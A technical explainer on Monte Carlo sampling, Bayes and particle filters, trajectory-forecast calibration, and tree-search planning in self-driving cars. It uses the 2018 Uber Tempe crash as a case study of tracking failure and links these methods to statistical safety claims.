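# Monte Carlo methods and probabilistic reasoning in self-driving cars and drones: from sampled decisions to safety claims

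## Monte Carlo sampling and the probabilities a self-driving system uses

Monte Carlo methods estimate a quantity by drawing random samples and averaging the results. Self-driving cars and drones use them while moving to estimate where things are and how a manoeuvre might turn out. Their developers also use them in simulation to estimate how often the finished system fails. Both uses produce probabilities of collision. How strongly a low probability calculated by the vehicle supports a claim of a low crash rate depends on how both figures are calculated.

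### From sensor to steering wheel

A self-driving system repeats a chain of steps many times a second, each time with new sensor readings. The readings come from cameras, radar, and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). State estimation turns them into a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible states of the world, given everything sensed so far. Forecasting extends the belief a few seconds ahead, over what other road users may do. The planner chooses the vehicle's manoeuvre and trajectory, and control turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands.

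A car is waiting at a junction to turn left, in a country that drives on the right. The light is green but there is no green arrow, so the car has to find a gap in the oncoming traffic (an unprotected left turn). A pedestrian stands mostly hidden behind a van that has stopped in the street the car will enter. The camera picks up a head and a shoulder for a few frames, and the lidar returns a handful of points. The system has only a rough speed for a distant oncoming car and cannot directly tell whether the pedestrian is about to step out. *Collision Probability Estimation for Optimization-based Vehicular Motion Planning* (2025) lists the usual reasons why an automated vehicle has limited knowledge of its surroundings, all of which apply here: sensor range, obstructed sight, noisy data and missing information about other people's intentions.

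### The Monte Carlo estimate and its error

Suppose the planner needs the probability p that turning now ends in a collision. Calculating p exactly would require integrating over every possible position, speed and intention of everyone nearby, which is rarely possible. Instead, the planner samples one possible situation from its belief, such as a pedestrian at a particular spot walking in a particular direction and an oncoming car at a particular speed. It then simulates the candidate trajectory in that situation and records 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. It repeats this n times and averages the results. If 20 of 1,000 samples end in a collision, the Monte Carlo estimate of p is 2%.

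How good is that estimate? A statistics handout from Carnegie Mellon University gives the derivation. Each recorded 0 or 1 has mean p and variance p(1 − p). The average of n independent records therefore also has mean p, so it is right on average, and its variance is p(1 − p)/n. The standard error, which is the typical distance between estimate and truth, is the square root:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

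With p = 0.02 and n = 1,000, this comes to about 0.0044, or less than half a percentage point. Halving it takes four times as many samples. The formula doesn't include the number of uncertain quantities, which is much of the method's appeal. For the same p and the same accuracy, a scene with thirty road users needs no more samples than a scene with two, though each sample takes more computation.

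Rare events are where it gets expensive. An error of 0.0044 is tolerable when p is 0.02 and useless when p is 0.000001, so what matters is the error relative to p:

relative standard error = √((1 − p)/(np))

For small p this is close to 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of collisions in n samples. A 10% relative standard error therefore takes about 100 collisions, which means 4,900 samples at p = 0.02 and about 100 million at p = 0.000001. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) derives the same scaling for crude Monte Carlo, which samples situations as often as they are expected to occur and counts the failures. The required number of samples grows in proportion to 1/p. Importance sampling can reduce it by drawing dangerous cases more often than they occur and then weighting each result to correct for the oversampling.

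### No failures in n trials

When failures are rare, the samples often contain none. The estimated failure probability is then zero, and the standard error formula also gives zero, which is absurd because a thousand samples without a collision do not establish that collisions are impossible.

A confidence bound handles this case: a limit on an unknown rate, produced by a method that is wrong at most a stated fraction of the time. If the true failure probability is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, find the p at which that chance drops to 5%:

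(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives this bound for small medical trials in which no patient suffers the adverse event. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, the bound is about 3/n. Any higher failure probability would produce a record with no failures less than 5% of the time.

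The same argument works for miles or hours instead of separate trials. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) takes it from ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise from a system's limitations rather than from broken parts. To show at 95% confidence that the rate of an event is no higher than an accepted rate r, a vehicle must drive about 3/r miles or hours without one.

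Three million trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that p is below one in a million, while estimating a p of one in a million to within 10% takes 100 million trials. The bound takes fewer trials because it shows only that p is below one in a million, not how far below. The test is also hard to pass, since even a system with a true failure probability of one in ten million, ten times better than required, has about a 26% chance of at least one failure in three million trials. The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct bound over many uses, not the probability that this particular system's p is below the bound.

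These calculations assume that trials are independent and that p stays the same from trial to trial. Independence means that, given p, the outcome of one trial carries no information about the next. Driving data can easily violate this assumption: a thousand passes by the same van on the same afternoon, with the same pedestrian, amount to far fewer than a thousand independent trials. Suppose 1,000 recorded turns consist of ten groups of 100, and every turn within a group has the same outcome. Then n is 10, and the bound after a clean record is 26% instead of 0.3%.

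Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, note that software updates and changing environments can undermine both assumptions, though the simple models may still be useful approximations. Betschinske and colleagues add that the test routes must contain enough of the situations the system will meet in service, since millions of incident-free motorway miles don't bound the risk of left turns.

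### Randomness, ignorance and the wrong model

In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind the approval of BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives by itself in motorway traffic jams while the driver stays ready to take over. They distinguish ignorance about the world, which shrinks as data is collected, from randomness in the world, such as whether a pedestrian walks into the lane in the next minute. Collecting data does not make the pedestrian less likely to do so.

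In one example from Werling and colleagues, three sensors each have 1,000 representative encounters with pedestrians and miss 0, 1 and 2 of them, respectively. Whether a sensor misses the next pedestrian is a matter of chance, governed by a failure probability that is itself unknown. For the sensor with no misses, the zero-failure bound allows a failure probability of up to about 0.3%. Werling and colleagues instead give the unknown probability a distribution, starting from the assumption that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and arrive at an average of 1/1002.

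The line between missing information and chance is not always sharp, and they do not think its exact position matters much, since probability theory can include both in a risk estimate. At the junction, the pedestrian is either facing the road or not. The system lacks that information, and creeping forward a metre may provide it. What the pedestrian does next is closer to chance. The planner can put a joint distribution over which way the pedestrian is facing and what they do next, and sample from it.

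Ignorance that isn't represented in the distribution is harder to deal with. Drawing more samples reduces sampling error, but not model error, which arises because the distribution sampled from differs from the real one. Suppose the planner's model gives a one in a thousand chance that an unseen second person is standing behind the van, but the true chance at this crossing, next to a school, is one in a hundred. The estimated risk from that second person is then ten times too low. Drawing a billion samples instead of a thousand would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be ten times too low.

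Published error bars usually cover only sampling error. In a worked example with deliberately simplified numbers, Werling and colleagues simulate an object partly blocking the lane. From 100,000 samples, they estimate the probability of a severe or fatal injury in that scenario at 5.6 in 100,000, plus or minus about 1.1. They write that in 95% of runs the interval contains "the actual risk defined by the BN". The BN, or Bayesian network, is their probabilistic model of the scenario and the system. Their statement is correct, but it covers only the risk as the model defines it. If the model overstates how far away the sensors detect the object, more samples will narrow the interval around the wrong value.

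Zhao and colleagues write the difference between a failure estimate from simulation and one from the road as a sum of separate terms. Each estimate has a sampling error, which more data reduces. Another term is the simulator's bias, the difference between the true failure probabilities in the simulator and on the road, which only a better simulator reduces.

### Three probabilities of failure

Discussions of self-driving safety move between three quantities that sound alike.

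| Quantity | Who computes it | From what | Conditional on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-time collision probability | The planner, while driving | The current belief, the forecasts and one candidate trajectory | What the sensors have picked up, the forecasting model, and the car following that trajectory |
| Simulated failure rate | Engineers, before or between releases | Many runs of the whole system in a simulator | The simulator, the assumed mix of situations, the software version |
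| Road failure rate | Nobody, directly; developers, regulators and researchers estimate or bound it | Counts of events and of miles, hours or trips | Where, when and with which software the vehicles drove |

A planner that uses collision probability to choose a trajectory relies on assumptions about how obstacles move and how severe a collision would be. The planner in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) uses model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which chooses a trajectory by weighting random samples. It estimates the joint collision probability for each candidate by Monte Carlo, assuming that obstacles move independently of one another once the forecasts are given, which is wrong for two friends crossing together. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026) observes that when a planner treats collision severity as constant, risk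 reduces to the probability of collision. Such a planner gives a brush at walking pace the same weight as an impact at 50 km/h.

Adding up these collision probabilities over a drive does not give a crash rate. The planner computes a new probability many times a second for the same pedestrian, so the sum counts one danger repeatedly. The car also replans and brakes, so it never finishes most of the candidate trajectories. Both effects make the total too high. A pedestrian whom the sensors missed and who is absent from the belief adds nothing to the sum, which makes it too low.

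A simulated failure rate covers the whole chain, including missed pedestrians, as long as the simulator reproduces the reasons for missing them. Zhao and colleagues define the rate per scenario, as how often the system fails in situations drawn at random from its operational profile. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the situations a system meets within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is designed to operate. If the domain allows the car to attempt an unprotected left turn in the rain, the profile specifies how often a van is in the way.

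Engineers can use a simulator to find failures without a profile, but they need one, or something like it, to estimate how often failures occur. The Stanford AI Lab's overview of the field distinguishes searching for any sequence of disturbances that makes a system fail from estimating how likely failure is. The second task requires a probability model of the disturbances, which comes from experts or real-world data. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) likewise notes that, for safety-critical software in general, a counterexample shows that failure is possible but not whether the failure rate meets the required bound.

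Comparing a rate per scenario with ordinary driving also requires converting it to a rate per hour or mile. Werling and colleagues do this by multiplying the rate by how often the scenario occurs. Their blocked-lane scenario occurs 0.02 times an hour, so 5.6 severe or fatal injuries per 100,000 occurrences become about 1.1 per million hours. They treat the 0.02 as exact when calculating the error bar, so it doesn't include uncertainty about how often the scenario occurs.

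The public cares about the failure rate on the road, which nobody can look up. Counts of the worst harms are tiny, since the benchmark for human drivers that Arief and colleagues cite is about 1.5 per 100 million miles.

### What a safety claim has to state

A safety claim is a statement that the road failure rate for a named kind of harm is below a stated value, with a stated confidence and under stated conditions. In the running example, the claim might be that, with 95% confidence, this car on its current software injures a pedestrian in fewer than one in a million unprotected left turns at signalled junctions in dry daylight. By the 3/n rule, supporting this claim through road testing alone would require about three million independent and representative turns without a pedestrian injury.

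Each part involves a choice that changes the result. Werling and colleagues grade harm in three levels, from light injury to death, and count only self-inflicted crashes, leaving out collisions that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent. This is a reasonable way to judge a driving system, but it means that the rate does not cover everyone hurt in a crash with the car, and that someone has to decide who was at fault. They measure exposure in hours, for a system that works in jams at up to 60 km/h, so a comparison with human drivers only makes sense if the human rate is also per hour of driving in similar jams.

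They bound the system's rate by requiring it to be lower than the human rate by a safety factor at every injury level. With accident figures made up for illustration, 150 severe or fatal injuries in a billion hours of manual driving give a human rate of 1.5 per 10 million hours. Even without a safety factor, it would take about 20 million hours without such an injury to show by road driving alone, at 95% confidence, that a system stays below that rate. Following ISO 21448, Betschinske and colleagues call the tolerable rate the acceptance criterion and the required hours a validation target, meaning the test result that counts as evidence for meeting the criterion. A different test method can change the target without changing the criterion.

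## Estimating the present state and forecasting other road users

The collision probability that a planner computes can be no better than the belief it samples from. Many systems keep that belief current with some form of the Bayes filter, a two-step calculation that repeats whenever a new sensor reading arrives. Write x for the state now (a pedestrian's position and speed, say), x′ for the state one step earlier, and z for the new reading:

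predict: bel⁻(x) = ∫ p(x | x′) bel(x′) dx′

correct: bel(x) ∝ p(z | x) bel⁻(x)

The prediction step carries the old belief forward through a motion model, p(x | x′). This usually spreads the belief out, because people may speed up, slow down or turn. The correction step multiplies the result by the likelihood p(z | x), the probability of getting the reading z if the true state were x. The sign ∝ means the product must still be divided by a constant so that the probabilities add up to one.

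Suppose the system starts with a 20% probability that the pedestrian behind the van is about to cross. A camera-based detector reports "looking away" for 20% of people who are about to cross and 70% of people who are not. One such report lowers the probability to (0.2 × 0.2)/(0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7), or 6.7%.

### Particle filters

The sums are easy with two possible states, but for continuous positions and speeds, the integral in the prediction step rarely has an exact solution. The Kalman filter solves it when motion and sensors are linear and all errors follow a bell curve. The resulting belief is also a bell curve, which has only one peak, but if a car could be on either of two similar-looking streets, the belief must have two peaks.

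A particle filter can represent such a belief. It uses a few hundred or a few thousand samples, called particles, each of which is one complete guess at the state. Every cycle has three steps:

1. Propagate: move each particle forward by drawing from the motion model, so that each gets its own random error.
2. Weight: give each particle a weight proportional to the likelihood of the new reading at that particle's state, then divide all the weights by their sum.
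3. Resample: draw a new set of the same size from the old one, with replacement, choosing each particle with probability equal to its weight.

Monte Carlo localisation uses this procedure to find the vehicle's own position on a map. Suppose a car is driving along a straight street, and five particles represent its possible distances from the last junction. The wheel sensors report 10 m of travel, so each particle moves 10 m plus a small random error. The map shows a lamp post 50 m from the junction, and the lidar measures 26 m to it with a standard error of 2 m. This reading best fits a car 24 m from the junction. Each particle's likelihood is proportional to exp(−d²/8), where d is the difference in metres between the particle's distance to the post and the measured 26 m.

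| Before moving (m) | After moving (m) | Distance to post (m) | Relative likelihood | Normalised weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 | 20 | 30 | 0.135 | 0.054 |
| 12.5 | 22 | 28 | 0.607 | 0.244 |
| 13.5 | 24 | 26 | 1.000 | 0.403 |
| 16.0 | 26 | 24 | 0.607 | 0.244 |
| 18.5 | 28 | 22 | 0.135 | 0.054 |

The weighted average puts the car at 24 m. Resampling might draw the particle at 22 m twice, the one at 24 m twice and the one at 26 m once, dropping the two outer particles.

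The effective sample size measures how many particles are still doing useful work:

effective sample size = 1/Σw²

where the w are the normalised weights. Here it is 1/0.287, or about 3.5. Five equal weights would give 5, and a single particle with all the weight would give 1.

### How a belief becomes too narrow

Resampling only copies existing particles, and a new reading only reweights them, so neither can restore the particles near the true state once they have all disappeared. Suppose 100 particles describe the pedestrian, and in one of them the pedestrian is stepping into the road. Even if the next reading fits all 100 equally well, the chance that 100 random draws all miss that particle is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If they do, the estimated collision probability omits that danger until the motion model happens to generate another such particle.

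A more accurate sensor can make this worse. With a standard error of 0.2 m instead of 2 m, the particle at 24 m in the table would receive nearly all the weight, and the five particles would become copies of it after a single reading. Common remedies are to use more particles, to resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold such as half the number of particles, to space the draws evenly, and to scatter a few new particles across the map in each cycle.

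Adding particles doesn't correct a wrong likelihood. Multiplying the likelihoods of several readings is correct only if their errors are independent given the state. Suppose ten lidar returns from the lamp post all share one error because the map has the post in the wrong place. A filter that treats them as independent shrinks the standard error from 2 m to 2/√10, or 0.63 m, while the real standard error is still 2 m. A 95% interval computed from the smaller figure would contain the car's true position only about 46% of the time.

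The same mistake causes a larger error in the belief about the pedestrian. If the detector reports "looking away" in ten frames within one second, and the filter treats them as ten independent observations, the probability of crossing falls from 20% to about 0.9 in a million. If all ten frames show the same glance, the probability should be close to the 6.7% that one report gives. To correct for this, engineers can widen the assumed sensor error, use fewer frames, or add the shared error to the state so that the filter estimates it too.

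### The tracking failure in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 with a developmental self-driving system from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the system's output from its logs in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph.

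The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for its class. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a lane would continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to objects classed as "other" and treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software ignored its earlier positions when making the new prediction.

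| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
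| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Speed cannot be estimated from a single position. Two positions a second apart, each accurate to 0.2 m, give the speed to within about 0.3 m/s, enough to show that someone is crossing a road at a walking pace of 1.4 m/s. The sensors had her in view for more than five seconds, but the software discarded her earlier positions whenever it changed her class. A Bayes filter can avoid this by treating the class as another uncertain part of the state. It might assign a 40% probability to a vehicle, 30% to a bicycle and 30% to a pedestrian, while every position reading improves the speed estimate under all three. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2026) examines designs that pass class uncertainty on to forecasting and planning. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep the tracking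 history when the class changes.

Even when the label held long enough for some history to build up, at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane, because that was the goal for the class. The NTSB found that the design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians. The software might have predicted a mid-block crossing from her observed speed, but only if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian, which it never did. A planner that sampled a million futures from these predictions would have found almost no risk until about 1.5 seconds before impact.

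By 1.2 seconds before impact, Uber's system could not avoid the pedestrian without braking harder than its limits allowed. It then suppressed braking for one second, as designed, to guard against false alarms. The car hit her at 39 mph. The NTSB named the safety operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften the impact.

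### Sampled trajectories

Uber's software built its path predictions from goals and past positions. Newer systems usually use a neural network trained on recorded traffic. *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026) describes the standard task. The network receives a map and the recent movements of nearby road users, and for each road user it outputs K possible trajectories, usually six, each with a confidence score. The paper uses a benchmark from the self-driving company Waymo, in which the network gets 1.1 seconds of history and has to predict the next 8 seconds. Some networks output a fixed number of trajectories with a spread around each, while others build a trajectory piece by piece and can generate as many samples as the planner needs.

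At the junction, the forecaster might give the oncoming car a 70% chance of driving straight on, 20% of turning off and 10% of slowing to let the waiting car go. A marginal forecast gives each road user a separate list like this. A joint forecast samples all road users' futures together, so each sample is one consistent scene. Waymo runs benchmarks for both, and *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) reports on the joint one, in which a model must predict the futures of two interacting road users at once.

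When road users influence each other, treating them as independent can make a collision estimate too low or too high. Suppose two friends stand at the kerb, each with a 10% chance of stepping out, and they always move together. If the car can steer round one person but not two, the chance that they block its way is 10%, but sampling each friend separately gives 1%. If one person in the road is enough to cause a collision, separate sampling gives 19% instead of the correct 10%.

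Many planners accept this error because assuming independence simplifies the calculation. *CoSel* (Li, Que and colleagues, 2026) computes the probability that a trajectory avoids collisions by multiplying one factor per road user. Each factor combines the probability that the road user exists with the share of their forecast futures that miss the car. Li and colleagues call independence an approximation because interacting road users are correlated.

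### Why the best of K samples is a weak test

The usual score for a forecaster is the distance between where the road user ended up and the closest of the K predicted endpoints, averaged over many recordings. This score ignores the probability the forecaster assigns to each prediction. Suppose two forecasters output the same six trajectories for a pedestrian, one of which leads into the road. The first gives that trajectory a probability of 10%, and the second gives it 0.1%. Both get the same score, but the planner's estimate of the risk from this pedestrian is 100 times higher with the first forecaster.

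Argoverse 2, another large benchmark, uses a score that adds a penalty of (1 − p)², where p is the probability given to the closest trajectory. With more than two possible futures, the wrong probabilities can give a lower average penalty than the true ones. If three well-separated futures have true probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, stating those figures gives an average penalty of 0.40, while stating 61%, 36% and 3% gives 0.39. Training towards this score pushes the probability of the least likely future, which is often the dangerous one, far below its true value.

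The number of guesses also affects best-of-K scores. In *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction*, Marvi, Rist and colleagues (2025) compared forecasters that output a few trajectories with sampling methods that produced 30. The larger pool is more likely to contain a close match by luck, so they grouped the 30 into clusters and scored the cluster averages. *Revisiting Numerical Forecasting Models for Language-Based Trajectory Prediction* (2026) notes that best-of-20 scores can improve even when the probabilities are no better calibrated and the samples still miss some plausible futures.

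Knoche and colleagues use the standard scores to assess a forecaster's whole distribution. They draw many samples from the distribution and choose the six endpoints that would give the lowest average error if those samples were the true outcomes. If the distribution is accurate, choosing endpoints this way should also reduce the error on real traffic. The average error fell from 1.22 m to 1.02 m for a network trained to give high probability to the position observed at each time step. It rose slightly, from 1.05 m to 1.08 m, when the same network was trained in the common way, in which each example adjusts only the closest predicted trajectory.

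QCNet, an established forecaster, did much worse with the chosen endpoints. Knoche and colleagues trace this to the spread it predicts around each position, which is aligned with the vehicle's initial heading. On a bend, the vehicle soon turns away from that heading, and the network compensates by predicting too wide a spread.

Their results also show how much a score depends on which six trajectories are reported. They used the same network and the same distribution to choose two sets of six endpoints, one to minimise distance and the other to cover as many different futures as possible. On Waymo's test set, the average error was 1.03 m for the first set and 1.33 m for the second.

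### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 10% probability happen 10% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) gives an example with regions instead of events, in which a 90% region around a predicted trajectory should contain the true trajectory 90% of the time.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification* (2025) defines it by sorting forecasts into bins according to their stated probability. Within each bin, it takes the difference between the stated probability and the observed frequency. The bins then contribute according to how many forecasts they hold:

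expected calibration error = Σ (n_b/n) × |observed frequency_b − stated probability_b|

On the Argoverse 1 recordings, Marvi and colleagues measured a calibration error of 0.04 for HiVT, a standard forecaster, meaning that its stated probabilities differed from observed frequencies by four percentage points on average. Versions with ensembles or dropout sampling had errors of 0.04 to 0.05. Their own network, which outputs a distribution over the probabilities, had an error that rounded to 0.00 on Argoverse 1 and 0.01 on Argoverse 2.

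*Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) uses a Bayes filter to estimate the probability that a nearby car is about to change lanes. Before any correction, the calibration error of the filter's probabilities was below 10% for every model and below 6% for one of them. For probabilities between 0.2 and 0.4, the calibration curve was well above the diagonal, which on the usual plot means that lane changes happened more often than the filter predicted.

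Neither measurement concerns collisions. Li and colleagues compared the predicted collision risk of test trajectories with how often those trajectories led to a collision in simulated towns that were not in the predictor's training data. A predicted risk of 0.35 corresponded to an observed frequency of 0.24, so the predictor overestimated the risk by almost half. This error is on the safe side, but the test used constant-speed trajectories and a level of risk far above anything acceptable on a road.

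Errors in small probabilities have little effect on these averages. Suppose one forecast in a hundred concerns a pedestrian at the kerb, and the forecaster gives each such pedestrian a 0.1% chance of stepping out when the true figure is 1%. This adds 0.01 × 0.009, or 0.00009, to the expected calibration error. A forecaster whose error rounds to 0.00 could therefore still understate the probability of the most dangerous event in its data by a factor of ten. Checking a stated probability of one in a thousand to within 10% takes about 100,000 forecasts for pedestrians in comparable situations, and few datasets contain that many.

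Good calibration on average doesn't make a forecast informative. A forecaster that gives every pedestrian the citywide frequency of stepping into the road is perfectly calibrated in that city, but it can't distinguish pedestrians who are likely to step out from those who aren't. Developers therefore also use scores such as the negative log-likelihood, which averages −log p over the outcomes that occurred, where p is the probability or probability density the forecaster gave each one. On average, this score is best when the forecast distribution matches the true one. *AeroCast* (2026), which forecasts the paths of other aircraft, reports it alongside calibration error and the error of the best of five samples.

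Calibration also affects what the vehicle does. In *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026), a planner designed to avoid pedestrians succeeded more often when its forecaster's confidence levels were better calibrated. A lower average position error did not necessarily help. The planner also took somewhat longer routes with better calibration, because the regions forecast around pedestrians were sometimes larger.

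### Ensembles, dropout and unfamiliar scenes

A forecasting model is trained on a finite set of recordings, and a different set would have produced somewhat different forecasts. Ensembles and dropout sampling try to estimate this model uncertainty from the spread among several forecasts.

A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Dropout sampling needs only one network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, and if developers leave it on afterwards, each pass through the network gives a slightly different forecast.

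*Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (Chugh and Dorn, 2026) uses both methods to forecast five seconds of motorway driving from three seconds of observation. Each pass outputs an average and a variance for another vehicle's acceleration and turning rate. Chugh and Dorn draw many values from these distributions and run them through a simple model of how a vehicle moves to produce a bundle of trajectories for each pass. The spread within a bundle represents randomness in driving and sensing, and the spread between the bundles' averages represents uncertainty about the model.

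The two parts add up. For an ensemble, *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and trajectory optimisation* (2025) gives the rule:

total variance = average of the networks' variances + variance of the networks' means

Suppose three networks predict that the oncoming car will travel 40, 42 and 47 m in the next three seconds, each with a standard deviation of 2 m. The average variance is 4 m² and the variance of the means is 8.7 m², so the total variance is 12.7 m² and the standard deviation is 3.6 m. A planner that used only one network would assume a standard deviation of 2 m.

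Chugh and Dorn point out that neither method guarantees calibration, and they adjust their regions afterwards with conformal prediction, which makes corrections based on past errors. The theory behind dropout sampling is also in dispute. Its inventors presented it as a way to approximate Bayesian inference over the network's weights, but *Uncertainty Tube Visualization of Particle Trajectories* (2025) notes that it is hard to argue rigorously that the samples come from a true Bayesian distribution. In that paper's tests on fluid flow, dropout gave more spread than an ensemble in a region where uncertainty was low and less where it was high, although both methods are supposed to measure the same uncertainty.

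Unfamiliar scenes are the harder problem for these methods, and the most important one to solve. The networks in an ensemble share their training data and design, so they can all make the same mistake. Uber's path predictor treated unknown objects as stationary, so ten copies of it would all have predicted that the woman in Tempe was standing still. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues more generally that the spread over model weights shrinks as the amount of familiar data grows, until it is small everywhere. Unfamiliar inputs still exist at that point, so a small spread cannot show that an input is familiar.

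Marvi and colleagues report, more encouragingly, that their network's uncertainty was higher in the kinds of scene that were rare in the data, but those scenes came from the same collection of recordings as the training set. Most of the forecasts they singled out for large errors were of fast, straight driving, where small mistakes add up over distance, rather than the ambiguous encounters to which the network gave high uncertainty. The survey of motion prediction reports more broadly that current systems' uncertainty estimates are often too high in familiar scenes and too low in new or complicated ones.

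Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, describe such failures as often silent, because the forecasts still look plausible and the reported uncertainty does not rise. Guo and Su (2025) argue in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* that a forecast can be wrong even when the scene passes every check on individual frames, so checking camera images for anything unusual may not be enough. Their monitors instead compare each road user's actual position with the earlier forecast and raise an alarm once the pattern of errors has clearly changed. The 2026 method shortened the delay before the alarm on three sets of real driving data, but it cannot remove the delay, because the error of a three-second forecast becomes known only three seconds later. Errors in half-second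 forecasts show up sooner, but in Tempe the time from first detection to impact was 5.6 seconds.

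## Choosing a manoeuvre by searching sampled futures

Once the planner has a belief and a set of forecasts, it has to choose an action, and the best action often depends on what the car can do a second later. Creeping forward at the junction is worthwhile only because the car can then turn or stop, depending on what comes into view. Many planners therefore search through sequences of actions and simulate where each sequence leads.

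### The left turn as a decision problem

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a chain of decisions with five ingredients: the possible states, the possible actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The planner looks for the actions with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards:

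return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In an MDP the planner always knows the current state. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) drops that assumption. It adds a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each state, and the planner chooses actions from a belief, which it updates with the Bayes filter. The left turn can be written out like this, with rewards made up for the example:

| Part of the POMDP | In the left turn |
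|---|---|
| State | Positions and speeds of the car, the oncoming car and the pedestrian, and what the other two intend to do |
| Actions | Turn, creep forward a metre, or wait a second |
| Transition probabilities | How everyone moves next, including the chance that the pedestrian steps out |
| Observations | Camera detections and lidar returns |
| Observation probabilities | For example, a 20% chance of a "looking away" report if the pedestrian is about to cross |
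| Rewards | +10 for completing the turn, −1 for creeping, −0.5 for waiting, −1,000 for a collision |

The planner cannot compute an exact solution for a scene like this. With three actions and ten distinguishable observations per step, there are 30⁵, or about 24 million, possible five-step histories. When a few numbers describe the whole situation, engineers can compute the best action for every case in advance and store it in a table, as they do for aircraft collision avoidance. A city street has too many cases, so the planner searches from its current situation for each decision.

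### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search spends most of its simulations on the actions that have looked best so far. It builds a tree whose root is the present state and whose branches are actions, and it repeats four steps until time runs out:

1. Selection: starting from the root, follow the tree downwards, choosing an action at each state by a formula that balances good results against lack of trials.
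2. Expansion: on reaching a state that is not yet in the tree, add it.
3. Evaluation: estimate the return from there, usually by simulating the rest of the drive with a simple driving rule. This simulation is a rollout.
4. Backup: go back up the path and update the visit count and average return of every action on it.

Peridis, Troullinos and colleagues (2026), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Neural Network Guidance for Lane-Free Autonomous Driving*, give the usual selection formula, an upper confidence bound:

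score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + C √(ln N(s) / N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average return so far after taking action a in state s, N(s) is the number of visits to state s, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried action a there, and C sets the weight given to exploration.

After 100 simulations of the left turn, the search might have tried turning 70 times with an average return of 7, creeping 20 times with an average of 6, and waiting 10 times with an average of −0.5. With C = 5, the scores are 8.3, 8.4 and 2.9. Creeping gets the next simulation even though turning has the higher average, because an average over 20 trials is less certain than one over 70. When time is up, the planner takes the action with the highest average or the most visits.

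### Searching from a belief

POMCP (partially observable Monte Carlo planning), which Silver and Veness introduced in 2010, extends this search to POMDPs. Each simulation starts by drawing one particle from the belief and treating it as the true state. The simulator then generates observations as well as movements, and the tree branches on both. Each node stands for a history, such as "crept forward, then saw a leg", instead of a state. The action chosen there depends only on that history, so the search cannot use information that the car would not have.

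After the car acts and receives a real observation, the matching branch becomes the new root, and the particles that passed through it can serve as the new belief. If the observation was unlikely, few particles will have passed through that branch, so the new belief will be a rough approximation when the car most needs a good one.

A lidar reading never repeats exactly, so with raw sensor values every simulation would open a new branch after its first step. Extensions such as POMCPOW handle continuous observations by limiting the number of branches and weighting the particles in each.

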